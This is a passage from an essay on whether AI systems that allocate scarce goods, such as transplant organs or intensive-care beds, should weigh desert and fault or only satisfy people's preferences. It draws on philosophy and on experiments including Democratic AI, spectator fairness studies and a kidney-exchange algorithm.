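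The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues from a series of cases. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate a man's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. Most people would say he isn't responsible. In the second, the scientists instead program him at the start of his life. In the third, a harsh upbringing shapes him, and in the last, he is an ordinary person whose decision follows from earlier causes. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring cases that would make the man responsible in one and not in the other.

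Compatibilists think that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Many say that responsibility requires an ability to recognise reasons and act on them. Bill had this ability if he would have avoided the risk had he seen a good enough reason to. The manipulated man in Pereboom's example can have the same ability, so compatibilists must either hold him responsible too or explain why control by another person is worse than control by impersonal causes. Both options are uncomfortable, but so is the conclusion that no one has ever deserved blame.

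Someone undecided about free will can still give desert some weight. Suppose Bill's fault would reduce the value of his gain by 20% if basic desert is real, and that an allocator believes with probability p that it is. The expected value of treating Bill is then 10.1 × (1 − 0.2p). If p is more than about 5%, this is below Ann's 10, and Ann comes first. Many philosophers doubt that we should average over moral possibilities like this. Sceptics also argue that we need to be very sure people are responsible before we make them suffer for what they did. That is a strong reason not to punish when we are unsure, because we can leave the offender alone. It is a weaker reason when there is only one course of treatment, because either Ann or Bill will go without it.

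Even if sceptics about basic desert are right, it doesn't follow that an allocator should maximise total preference satisfaction. Claims based on need or equality don't depend on anyone having acted freely. Rawls rejected desert as a basis for economic shares, but he also rejected utilitarianism and gave priority to the worst-off. Sceptics can also accept forward-looking reasons for treating one person before another, such as discouraging dangerous behaviour.

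### If no moral claim is true

Some people doubt morality as a whole, including desert. Moral error theorists hold that moral claims are meant to describe facts about what we ought to do, and that no such facts exist, so none of these claims is true. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of this view in 1977. He thought that facts that by themselves gave everyone a reason to act, whatever they wanted, would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would have no ordinary way of learning about them. He also thought that differences in how people live explain moral disagreement better than differences in their access to moral facts.

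Error theory removes the moral case for desert, but it also removes the moral case for counting preferences alone. A designer can infer from error theory that desert is a fiction, since "Ann deserves the treatment more" is a moral claim. But "an AI system should just give people what they want" is also a moral claim if it means that designers owe this to people or that it makes the world better. The claims that everyone's preferences count equally and that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it are moral claims too.

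Ng's argument for happiness is also open to the error theorist's objection. He observes that he values his own happiness for its own sake and that nearly everyone else values theirs. He goes on to say that it is rational, or at least highly moral, to want happiness for others too. An error theorist can accept the observation as a fact about what people want, but will deny that it gives anyone a moral reason to want happiness for others. Ng accepts that facts alone can't disprove a basic value judgement. Rejecting desert while keeping welfare requires an argument against desert in particular, such as the argument from free will.

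Designers who accept error theory can still have non-moral reasons to satisfy preferences. They may care about other people and want those people to have what they want. A company may find that customers pay for a system that does as they ask. People who disagree about morality may each expect to do better by sharing a system that serves all of them than by fighting over whose principles it should follow. A hospital or bank may face penalties if it ignores choices the law requires it to respect.

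None of these reasons supports building a system whose only aim is to satisfy preferences, with everyone's counted equally. A designer who cares about people may also care whether they earned what they have, and error theory gives no reason to prefer one concern to the other. A company has reason to give more weight to customers who pay more. In a bargain, people who can easily walk away can usually demand better terms, so the result need not give everyone's preferences equal weight. And if enough of the people bargaining want hard work rewarded or recklessness discouraged, they can make that part of the deal.

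## Whether counting people's wish for just deserts is enough

When people want hard work rewarded and recklessness discouraged, a system that satisfies preferences has some reason to do both. If it counts everything people care about, including what other people get, it will often divide goods much as a theory of desert would. It also has a reason to reward effort even if nobody cares about desert, because rewards encourage useful behaviour. And where people don't want someone rewarded, a defender of preference satisfaction can ask why an AI system should overrule them.

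### Rewards as incentives

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, studied a game in which four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% and then goes back to the players under some rule. If it is split equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 coins, and each of the others also gets 0.4. If each player starts with 10 coins, everyone ends up with 16 when they all put in everything and 10 when nobody puts in anything, yet each player does better by keeping their coins. In the experiment, contributions fell over the rounds under equal sharing. They rose when players instead got back 1.6 times their own contribution.

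A system that aimed only to maximize total satisfaction would therefore have a reason to pay contributors more. This reason is strongest for general rules. Suppose an employer promises a bonus and the worker finishes the job. Giving the money to someone who would enjoy it slightly more would now raise total satisfaction, but if everyone knew the employer did this, few would work for a promise. Harsanyi makes this argument about promises in his chapter of the book Sen and Williams edited. He thinks we should choose the rule that would do the most good if everyone knew about it, and then keep to it.

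Incentives and desert can still favour different people. Suppose two equally good nurses take the same unpopular night shifts, one out of devotion to the patients and the other only for a bonus. The bonus changes only the second nurse's behaviour, so the incentive argument supports paying it only to her, though few people would say that the devoted nurse deserves less.

The same problem arises in the coin game when players start with unequal amounts. Say one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while three others have 2 coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three rules would divide it as follows.

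| Rule for dividing the fund | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The last rule is close to luck egalitarianism, because a player's payout depends only on what he did with his coins, however many he received. But the richer player who puts in 5 of his 10 coins gets back 2.5, so he would do better to keep all 10. In the experiment, richer players' contributions stayed flat under this rule, which left less to share. A system that aims at a large fund has to pay the richer player enough to keep him contributing, even though he did nothing to earn his extra coins.

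Koster and colleagues then trained an AI system to find a rule that players would vote for. They recorded people playing, trained neural networks to imitate how those people played and voted, and had the system search for the rule that won the most simulated votes. They tested the results on new players and repeated the process. The final rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their own coins they put in, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. It won 66.2% of real players' votes against equal shares, 60.8% against payment by coins put in, and 54.5% against payment by fraction. When starting amounts were most unequal, the vote against payment by fraction was close to a tie.

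The system learned to penalise free riders because players preferred rules that did, as a defender of the preference objective would predict. Nobody had programmed it to treat free riders as deserving less. But the players were voting on rules that affected their own earnings, so we can't tell from their votes whether they thought free riders deserved to lose out or simply liked the rule's effect on their payouts.

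### What people choose when they have no stake

Other experiments remove self-interest by asking a third party to divide money between two strangers. In *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden hired 1,334 people online to do short tasks and matched them in pairs. One worker in each pair provisionally earned $6 and the other earned nothing. About 1,000 American and 1,000 Norwegian spectators then each decided how one real pair would share the money.

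Each spectator faced one of three situations, chosen at random. In the luck treatment, a lottery had decided who earned the $6. In the merit treatment, the more productive worker had earned it. The efficiency treatment also used a lottery, but each dollar given to the loser cost the winner $2, so an equal division left each worker with only $2.

| Spectators who divided the money equally | Luck | Merit | Efficiency |
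|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.5% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Norway | 78.4% | 35.6% | 76.0% |

In both countries, the source of the inequality greatly affected spectators' choices, while the cost of removing it had almost no effect. Most spectators in the efficiency treatment gave up a third of the money so that two strangers would get equal amounts. A system that maximised the workers' total income would have left all $6 with the lottery winner.

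Incentives don't easily explain the spectators' choices in the merit treatment. The 2016 version of the paper explains that the spectators knew the researchers had not announced the payment before the workers did the task, so it could not have affected how hard anyone worked. Ng could reply that the spectators were following a habit learned in ordinary life, where rewards do affect behaviour. But even if they were, the defender's argument requires only that they have the preference, not that it came from any particular source.

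Almås and colleagues use these choices to estimate how many people hold each of three views. Egalitarians would divide the money equally in both cases, libertarians would leave it where it is in both, and meritocrats would accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck. The researchers estimate the share of egalitarians as the percentage who divided equally in the merit treatment, and the share of libertarians as the percentage who gave the lottery winner everything in the luck treatment. For meritocrats, they subtract the percentage who favoured the winner under luck from the percentage who did so under merit. Since each spectator saw only one treatment, this estimates how common meritocrats are but doesn't show that any particular person is one.

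Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, used the same method with 271 MBA students at Cornell, many of whom are likely to run companies.

| Sample | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.8% |
| Norway | 35.6% | 42.5% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| MBA students | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

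Preuss and colleagues class many of the MBA students in the "other" group as weak meritocrats. These students let winners keep more when performance decided the result, but they also let lucky winners keep something extra. The MBA students cared much more about waste than the public did. On a scale from 0, when both workers get the same, to 1, when one gets everything, making redistribution costly raised the inequality students chose by 0.21. The increase was a statistically insignificant 0.01 in the American sample of Almås and colleagues.

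The largest study of this kind is *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Across the world, people cared substantially more about the source of an inequality than about the cost of reducing it. Countries differed mainly in whether people considered inequality caused by luck fair. According to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a news release about the study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes a follow-up in which Chinese five-year-olds accepted such inequality almost as readily as Chinese adults, while Norwegian children hardly accepted it at all.

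These experiments test attitudes to performance, which depends on talent and practice as well as effort. Spectators in the American and Norwegian study didn't know by how much one worker had outperformed the other. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief, provides some evidence about effort itself from an experiment on redistribution between rich and poor. How hard the poor had tried was the most important influence on how much redistribution both rich and poor people wanted. The defender is therefore right that many people want rewards to depend on what others have done, but not everyone does, and those who do disagree about how much it should matter.

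### The same work for different pay

In *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, Vallentyne objects that utilitarians respond to beliefs about justice and not to justice itself. The objection applies even if everyone has such beliefs. Suppose an AI system has $6 to divide between Carla and Dan, who did the same job, and Carla did it better. A dollar is worth the same to each of them, so their own preferences don't favour any division. There are 100 observers, and each one's dissatisfaction is the square of the gap between what Carla gets and what that observer thinks she should get. Almås and colleagues make a similar assumption in their model of spectators. The system satisfies the observers best by paying Carla the average of the amounts they think fair, because that minimises the sum of the squared gaps.

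| What observers think Carla should get | What the system pays her |
|---|---|
| 60 say $6 and 40 say $3 | $4.80 |
| 30 of the 60 change their minds, so 30 say $6 and 70 say $3 | $3.90 |
| Nobody changes their mind, but another 100 people hear of the case and say $3 | $3.90 |
| Nobody hears of the case | Any division is equally good |

Carla's work is the same in every row, but she can lose 90 cents because people change their minds or because more people are watching. She would also get about $4.29 instead of $4.80 if the 40 who favour $3 felt twice as strongly as the rest.

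The choice of observers also affects the result in the real experiments. In the luck treatment, the average American's choices imply that the lottery loser gets about $2.12 of the $6, while the MBA students' choices imply about $1.73.

One could answer that the observers' opinions are evidence of what Carla deserves, just as valuers' estimates are evidence of what a house is worth. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly treat the preferences that developers collect as information about what we care about, and usually not as what we care about in itself. A system that used opinions as evidence would have no reason to cut Carla's pay just because 100 people who knew nothing new had joined the audience. But it would be trying to find out what she deserves, so the defender would have given up the claim that satisfying preferences is the only aim.

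A more modest response is to correct the preferences first. Harsanyi would count only a person's "true" preferences, those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. This would help when people misjudge what somebody did. Cappelen, Falch and Tungodden (2019) examine the idea that people assume a man who falls behind has made less effort than a woman who does, and so deserves less help. If Dan's observers assumed this and were wrong about him, correcting their preferences would remove the mistake.

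Mistakes can also hide what people value. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that when information is limited, meritocrats can act like egalitarians if they ignore evidence about an individual case, and like libertarians if they ignore how often luck decides such cases. Andre (2021) finds that when circumstances have shaped a person's choices, people who judge merit don't correct for this, because they can't be sure what the person would have done in equal circumstances. A system that tried to correct these people's preferences would face the same uncertainty.

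Better information would not remove the main disagreement, however. The Americans and Norwegians had the same information about the source of the inequality and the cost of reducing it, but they still chose differently. Views also change with experience. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) describes research in which people who had been unemployed were less willing to recognise that others had earned what they had. In a randomised trial in the United States, children who attended preschool became more egalitarian than those who didn't. If Carla's observers had attended preschool, she might be paid less for the same work, even though their schooling seems irrelevant to what she deserves.

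### Preferences about other people's shares

Counting observers' preferences also raises a problem about fairness between Carla and Dan. In 1977 Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which concern what others get. He thought counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. Suppose Carla and Dan had done equally well, but Carla has 50 admirers who want her to have the money. Her admirers' wishes would be added to her own, while Dan would have only his own wish in his favor.

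The system counts each admirer's preference once, so strictly speaking it counts nobody twice. Dworkin's worry is more convincing as a complaint that Dan gets less because other people like him less. He would have the same complaint if they disliked his accent or his religion.

In an example from Sen and Williams, Mr A would rather not read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. They deny that the stronger desire has to matter more morally, because what B reads is her own business. A designer who agreed could give external preferences less weight or leave them out.

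Leaving out external preferences would solve Dan's problem, but it would also remove the preferences the defender relies on. The spectators gained nothing from their decisions, so their wish to reward merit was entirely external. The wishes of Carla's 100 observers would no longer count, and the system would have no reason to pay her more than Dan for doing better work. The incentive argument would still work, since it depends only on people's preferences about their own lives, but it can't help the devoted nurse.

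Harsanyi wanted to exclude less. He would leave out antisocial preferences such as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help that person hurt another out of ill will. He left the general question of which interests are legitimate for another occasion, but thought a satisfactory theory of this would be a major step forward.

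His list already causes trouble for desert because it includes resentment, which is a normal reaction to a colleague who takes credit for somebody else's work. The designer needs a filter that removes envy and malice but keeps deserved blame. A filter that removed every wish for someone to get less would be far too broad, because when the amount to share is fixed, wanting Carla to get more means wanting Dan to get less.

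A better filter would test whether the wish depends on what the other person did. An envious colleague wants Carla to have less however she got her money, whereas someone who objects to a free rider would stop objecting if he had done his share. The spectator experiments make roughly this comparison for whole groups, changing only how the winner won. Fewer than 1% of the American and Norwegian spectators gave the loser more than the winner, which suggests that hostility to winners is rare among people with no stake in the result, though it may be more common among rivals in the same office.

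This filter can remove much spite without taking a view on what people deserve. But it would also keep a man's wish to see his neighbour lose her job for leaving their religion, since he would not want this if she had stayed. Asking whether he would accept the same treatment if he left would rule out his wish if he is a hypocrite, but not if he sincerely believes that leaving deserves this punishment. The filter also doesn't limit how severe blame can be. One colleague may want a free rider to lose a day's pay and another may want him ruined, and both wishes pass because they depend on what he did.

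To exclude the neighbour's case, a designer has to decide that leaving a religion can't make anyone deserve to lose a job. That is a limited view about desert, since it rules out one desert base but doesn't settle whether effort matters more than results. A designer could take such limits from existing rights and laws without a full theory of desert. But no filter can separate deserved from undeserved blame in general unless someone has first decided which blame is deserved.

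### Democratic authority

The defender's best answer is to drop the claim that satisfying preferences is the same as justice. People disagree about desert, and perhaps an AI system should do what they decide because it has no authority to decide for them. Koster and colleagues give a similar reason for training their system to win votes. Researchers who chose the system's values themselves might bias it towards their own preferences.

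The spectator experiments strengthen this answer. Meritocrats are the largest group in both the United States and Norway but a minority in each, so a designer who built in their view would be imposing it on most people. The MBA results are also some reason not to leave the matter to future executives, who accept more inequality from luck than the American public does. Similar reasoning motivates attempts to learn from the public's judgements who should get priority for donated kidneys.

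Following a democratic decision differs from adding up preferences, and some of the differences help Carla. Suppose the staff at her firm vote in advance to give the more productive worker in any pair $5 of every $6. Carla then knows what good work will earn her, and another 100 people can't reduce her pay just by hearing about it. She is entitled to the $5 and can vote on whether to change the rule.

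Her reward would depend on opinion at least as much if the staff voted. If they had to choose between $6 and $3, a 60–40 majority would give her $6. If 30 of the 60 changed their minds before the next vote, she would get $3. Her pay would fall by $3, compared with 90 cents when the system took an average.

Majorities can also treat people unjustly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most of the people who label training data don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most, or letting some of them veto it, and having everyone with a stake negotiate the standards an AI system follows. These safeguards make the result more reasonable to accept, but somebody has to decide who has a stake and what they can veto, and the goal of satisfying preferences doesn't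 determine either.

Even a fair vote settles only what the system should do. People can accept a court's authority and still think it convicted the wrong person. Likewise, Carla can accept that the system should follow the staff's rule and still believe she deserved more than $5. If she is right, the rule is unjust to her, and a measure of how well it satisfies the staff's preferences won't show the injustice.

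## Scarce medical treatment and patients who helped cause their illness

Hospitals have to divide scarce treatment even though people disagree about desert. Elizabeth Shaw, in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*, notes that patients of Britain's National Health Service increasingly face restrictions on treatment because of certain kinds of unhealthy behaviour. A hospital might rank a heavy drinker lower for a transplant because it judges that the drinker is likely to gain less from the organ, or because it judges that the drinker is at fault for needing it. As in Bill's case, an AI system that counts only preference satisfaction gives fault no weight of its own.

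Suppose a new liver would give either of two patients ten more years if all went well. One is a heavy drinker with a 20% chance of drinking again, which would halve the gain, so the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 years. The other has an inherited disease with a 30% chance of returning, which would also halve the gain, so the expected gain is 8.5 years. If both patients value each extra year equally, a system built to satisfy preferences gives the liver to the drinker. An allocator who also reduced the drinker's gain by a fifth for fault, as in Kagan's example of a discount, would count the 9 years as 7.2 and choose the other patient.

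A hospital's rule is at least partly based on fault if it exempts people who did not cause their own risk, or if it still counts behaviour that no longer affects the outcome.

### Six months without alcohol

Transplant centres have long asked patients with alcohol-related liver disease to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. According to *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis*, the original purpose was to give the liver time to recover. By the late 1990s most American transplant programmes and insurers required the six months, although the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the country's transplant system, never formally recommended it. *Liver Transplantation for Alcohol-Related Liver Disease (ARLD)* reports that, in routine practice, the rule became a way to predict whether a patient would drink again.

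Some reasons for the rule are less medical. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* mentions a fear that the public and hospital staff would object to giving scarce livers to people with a "self-inflicted disease". *The dual role dilemma of liver transplantation health care professionals* adds the idea that patients should show they are responsible enough to avoid harmful drinking later. A preference objective would count the chance that a patient recovers without a transplant, because the liver could then go to someone else. It would also count the risk of relapse, and public disapproval if that made people less willing to donate, but it would not treat six months of sobriety as a way to earn a liver.

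Waiting makes medical sense for some patients. *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation*, a review from December 2025, reports that improvement after giving up alcohol generally comes within three to six months, though full recovery of function may take a year or two. It cites a Spanish study of 420 patients in which 9% left the waiting list because they improved, and 13% because they got worse or died. Patients with milder disease were more likely to improve, but nobody has validated a cut-off for deciding whom to keep waiting.

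The sickest patients often die during the wait. Some people with severe alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, do not respond to steroids, and only about a quarter of them survive six months. *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis* reports a study in which such patients did significantly better with an early transplant than without one.

Six months of sobriety is also a doubtful guide to later drinking. *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis* reports that a review of 22 studies found it a poor predictor of relapse, though the evidence conflicts. *Incidence and Risk Factors of Alcohol Relapse after Liver Transplantation* looked back at 98 patients in Taiwan, 16.3% of whom drank again after their transplants. Less than six months' abstinence was one of the two strongest risk factors, and it predicted relapse with 83.7% accuracy. But predicting that nobody would relapse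 would have been just as accurate, because 83.7% of the patients did not. Short abstinence may still be a warning sign, but this figure does not show that the six-month rule would help a hospital choose patients.

Relapse can lead to the loss of the new liver and an earlier death. But *Alcohol relapse and its predictors after liver transplantation for alcoholic liver disease* reports that patients with alcoholic liver disease survive as well after a transplant as people who receive livers for other reasons. In *Treatment of Decompensated Alcoholic Liver Disease*, 84% of 123 such patients were alive after one year and 72% after five, compared with 86.9% and 73.4% of cirrhosis patients in general. In another study that paper describes, 42% of recipients had drunk some alcohol within five years, but most research counts any drink as a relapse. An allocator interested only in expected benefit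 would therefore have little reason to rank drinkers lower as a group and good reason to assess each one's risk.

Practice has been moving away from a fixed period of abstinence. *Alcohol relapse and its predictors* described six months as mandatory in most centres, whereas the 2025 review describes the fixed period as the way centres originally chose patients and emphasises evaluation by a multidisciplinary team. Researchers have also proposed risk scores that draw on the advice of addiction specialists. If a centre still requires six months from someone who is unlikely to recover without a transplant and unlikely to relapse after one, the requirement in effect penalises that person for past drinking, whatever its official purpose.

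### Vaccination and the last intensive-care bed

In 2021 a task force that writes guidelines for North Texas hospitals considered taking COVID-19 vaccination into account when intensive care beds ran short. According to a leaked memo quoted by The Independent, doctors might consider vaccine status "as part of the physician's assessment of each individual's likelihood of survival", which is a reason based on expected benefit. Collman's *Doctors in North Texas considered taking COVID-19 patients' vaccination status into account* reported that a leader of the group later said vaccination would not be a factor.

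Voo and colleagues doubt that survival was the only motive for the draft policy. In The Hastings Center's *Should Covid Vaccination Status Be Used to Make Triage Decisions?*, they accept that vaccination makes severe illness less likely, but point out that there was not yet enough evidence on whether it improves the chances of someone who is already critically ill. The draft also made exceptions for people who were unvaccinated for reasons beyond their control, such as a medical condition or a carer's refusal, but made no similar exceptions for heart or lung disease. If being unvaccinated lowers a patient's chances, it presumably does so whatever the reason, so the exceptions make sense only if the policy was partly about fault.

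Expected benefit may even favour unvaccinated patients. *Needs to address clinicians' moral distress in treating unvaccinated COVID-19 patients* argues that they may be the most likely to benefit from intensive care. If a bed raised an unvaccinated patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points and a vaccinated patient's by 35, a hospital that always chose the vaccinated patient would save ten fewer lives, on average, over 200 such choices.

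In Common Dreams' *Vaxxed or unvaxxed who should get last hospital bed* (2022), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer proposes that hospitals at or near capacity announce a date after which vaccinated COVID-19 patients would have priority. The date would be far enough ahead for everyone to get fully vaccinated. If an unvaccinated patient already had the last bed and a vaccinated patient with equal or greater need arrived, the hospital would give the bed to the vaccinated patient. The policy might save more than ten lives by persuading people to get vaccinated.

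A system that counts only preference satisfaction could adopt Singer's policy if its warning led more people to get vaccinated. Voo and colleagues worry that it would backfire, because people who feel that a hospital is punishing them may become more reluctant to do so. If they are right, the incentive argument fails, but someone who thinks unvaccinated patients ought to bear the consequences of their choice can still support the policy.

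### Arguments about fault in triage

The main argument for counting fault is fairness to patients who took precautions. David Shaw, in *Vaccination status and intensive care unit triage* (2022), argues that equal priority for unvaccinated patients may itself be unjust when others have reduced their risk of needing a bed. Persad and Largent, in *COVID-19 Vaccine Refusal and Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, offer a framework for deciding when refusal may count, appealing partly to reciprocity, the idea that a community owes something to people who protect it. The objection that counting fault is too harsh is weaker here than in the case of the reckless driver, because with only one bed somebody must go without.

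The strongest objection may be that hospitals would examine some risks and ignore others. *Rationing, Responsibility, and Vaccination during COVID-19* (Park and Davies, 2023) compares two patients who both need a ventilator. Megan, who is 50, refuses vaccination because she fears side effects, but she lives alone, never leaves home and meets nobody. Pauline, who is 20, is vaccinated but flouts all other public health advice. A rule based on vaccination puts Pauline first, although Megan may have done more to avoid needing a ventilator.

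Christopher Robertson, whose argument Park and Davies discuss, replies that vaccination is the only behaviour a hospital can practically check. It is often in the medical record, whereas nobody can establish how crowded a wedding was or how well a patient's mask fitted. Park and Davies compare checking only vaccination to inspecting tickets on public transport, which isn't unfair just because some fare dodgers aren't caught. But Megan is more like someone who paid in a different way than a fare dodger. Vaccination is also a matter of degree, since people may have had one dose, two, or two and a booster.

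Records also leave out why people made their choices. In July 2022, 39% of people of Black Caribbean ethnicity in the United Kingdom were unvaccinated, compared with 9% of White British people. As possible reasons, Park and Davies mention inflexible working hours, caring duties and mistrust that past mistreatment can justify. If a hospital ranked patients by vaccination, some people would get lower priority for treatment because of these disadvantages. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* describes a Canadian discussion in which one participant called people who refused the vaccine reckless but wanted to exempt First Nations, Inuit and Métis people, whose distrust of the government the participant found understandable. Other participants thought responsibility should not count at all.

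Addiction makes it even harder to judge a drinker's fault. Some patients can't stay sober without support, and not all of them can get treatment. Someone who chose to start drinking may have had much less control years later, when the drinking did most of the damage. Cohen's idea of partial responsibility allows for this in principle, but a hospital applying it would need to know how much control the patient had and when.

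Doctors also have a professional reason to avoid the question. *Ethics of making patients responsible* distinguishes giving patients a task from blaming them when they fail at it. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking and, if the patient doesn't, try again without blaming them. Ranking patients by fault would require the doctor to assign blame, which conflicts with the ethical basis of the relationship. It would also give patients a reason to lie about how much they drink. They would still have that reason if an algorithm made the decision, because the algorithm would rely on what patients tell their doctors.

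Someone who thinks patients' responsibility for their illness matters can accept most of these objections and still favour Ann over Bill, because we stipulated that Bill knew the risk and took it anyway. Real hospitals seldom know that much about a patient, so the objections count more heavily against a general rule than against the principle behind it.

### A kidney exchange fitted to public opinion

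Designers can ask the public instead of settling the matter themselves. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried this with kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. These exchanges help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. Two patients can swap donors if each can use the other's, and longer cycles can include three or four pairs. Finding the best set of swaps in a large pool is too hard for a person, so exchanges use algorithms. The standard algorithm in the study finds as many transplants as possible and breaks ties arbitrarily.

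The researchers ran their surveys in 2016 and 2017. They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four facts about patients that a kidney allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age was the most popular category, with 80 responses in favour of considering it and 10 against, followed by health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use (53 to 5) and general health (44 to 9). Age had an advantage because the instructions gave it as an example. Only nine responses favoured considering criminal records, but Freedman and colleagues suspect that more people would have agreed if asked directly.

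They then reduced each of the three leading categories to two options, making eight possible patients. For behaviour, they chose drinking before diagnosis, because people can potentially control it and it can contribute to kidney disease. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of patients and decided who in each pair should get the one available kidney.

To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. If patients i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the model puts the probability that a respondent chooses i at

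pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The best-liked patient has a score of 1.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | About 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
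| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than a history of skin cancer did. The model predicts that people choosing between a 30-year-old who rarely drank but had had skin cancer and an otherwise healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily would pick the first about 70% of the time (0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103)).

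The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the matching with that many transplants whose patients have the highest total score. A patient's drinking can therefore never reduce the number of people who get a kidney. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because their respondents had only compared one patient with another, so their answers couldn't show whether two favoured patients should come before three others.

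Ties are common in this algorithm because it counts transplants without measuring how much each patient gains, so a tie-breaker based on public opinion can have a large effect. For Ann and Bill, it would matter only if their gains were exactly equal. In 20 simulations of five years each, both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall. The standard one treated all eight kinds of patient about equally, but the adapted one matched the best-liked kind nearly twice as often as the least-liked kind.

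Almost all of the difference between the two algorithms fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs did about equally well under both. A heavy drinker therefore lost very little in an easily matched pair but could lose a great deal in a hard-to-match one. Neither a believer in desert nor a luck egalitarian would want the penalty for drinking to depend on blood type.

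The patients' exact scores can change which matching wins. Under the original scores, a matching of the best-liked and least-liked patients totals 1.003 and beats a matching of two light-drinking 30-year-olds who have had cancer, which totals 0.472. The researchers also tried scores that kept the patients in the same order but were evenly spaced between 1 and 0.993. With those scores, the second matching would win by 1.998 to 1.993. Yet the two sets of scores gave almost the same results in the simulations, so the results depended almost entirely on how the public ranked the patients and little on how strongly people preferred one to another.

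The algorithm came to reflect the view that drinkers deserve less because the researchers asked people which facts should count, included drinking among them, and fitted the scores to the answers. Nobody programmed that view in as a principle. The preferences in those answers were external in Dworkin's sense, since respondents were choosing between strangers. Most respondents did not consider race an acceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out of the descriptions, and the scores could not directly reflect racial prejudice.

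The scores don't show why people ranked drinkers lower. Some respondents may have blamed them, while others may have expected heavy drinkers to take worse care of a new kidney. Either reason would lead to the same answer, and the descriptions gave no information about either. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a demonstration and did not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They thought a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. Researchers have since asked language models to make choices about kidneys too.

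### The reasons behind the choices

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 about which facts should matter for kidney allocation. Each participant then chose between two patients in each of three cases and explained the choices.

Participants who thought past drinking or smoking mattered gave both kinds of reason. One wanted to find patients who had such problems "under some level of control" before deciding how to allocate kidneys, a reason based on future benefit. Another thought past behaviour should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned, a reason based on fault. Some other participants would ignore past behaviour, and some wanted to know whether the patient had been treated for addiction. Some worried about counting obesity against patients because it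 might be due to genes or poverty, even if it affected how well a transplant would work.

Many computer models of moral judgement give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results. Several participants did assign points in roughly this way, but others did not. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, some ignored small differences in time on the waiting list, and some counted dependents only if they were young. Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. The sample is too small to show how common each pattern is, and people may not know or report all their reasons. Still, a model with fixed weights would misrepresent at least some of these participants.

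Suppose a man would take eight points off a patient for heavy drinking, but only if the patient had ignored a warning. He answers a survey that doesn't mention warnings, and he assumes that about half of the drinkers ignored one. A model fitted to his answers might take four points off every drinker, which is too much for those nobody warned and too little for the rest. Freedman and colleagues' scores avoid part of this problem because each of the eight patients has a separate score, so drinking can count differently at different ages, but the scores still can't account for facts that the survey left out.

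Most participants could see a use for AI in allocating kidneys, but 17 of the 20 urged caution and substantial human oversight. One reason to agree with them is that fitted scores can become outdated without anyone noticing. If a new treatment meant that past drinking no longer affected how long a transplanted kidney lasted, people who had ranked drinkers lower because of their prospects would presumably stop doing so, while people who had blamed them for drinking would not. The algorithm would keep giving a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily a score of 0.103, because the survey did not record why respondents ranked drinkers lower.

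## Hiring and lending: performance, effort and circumstance

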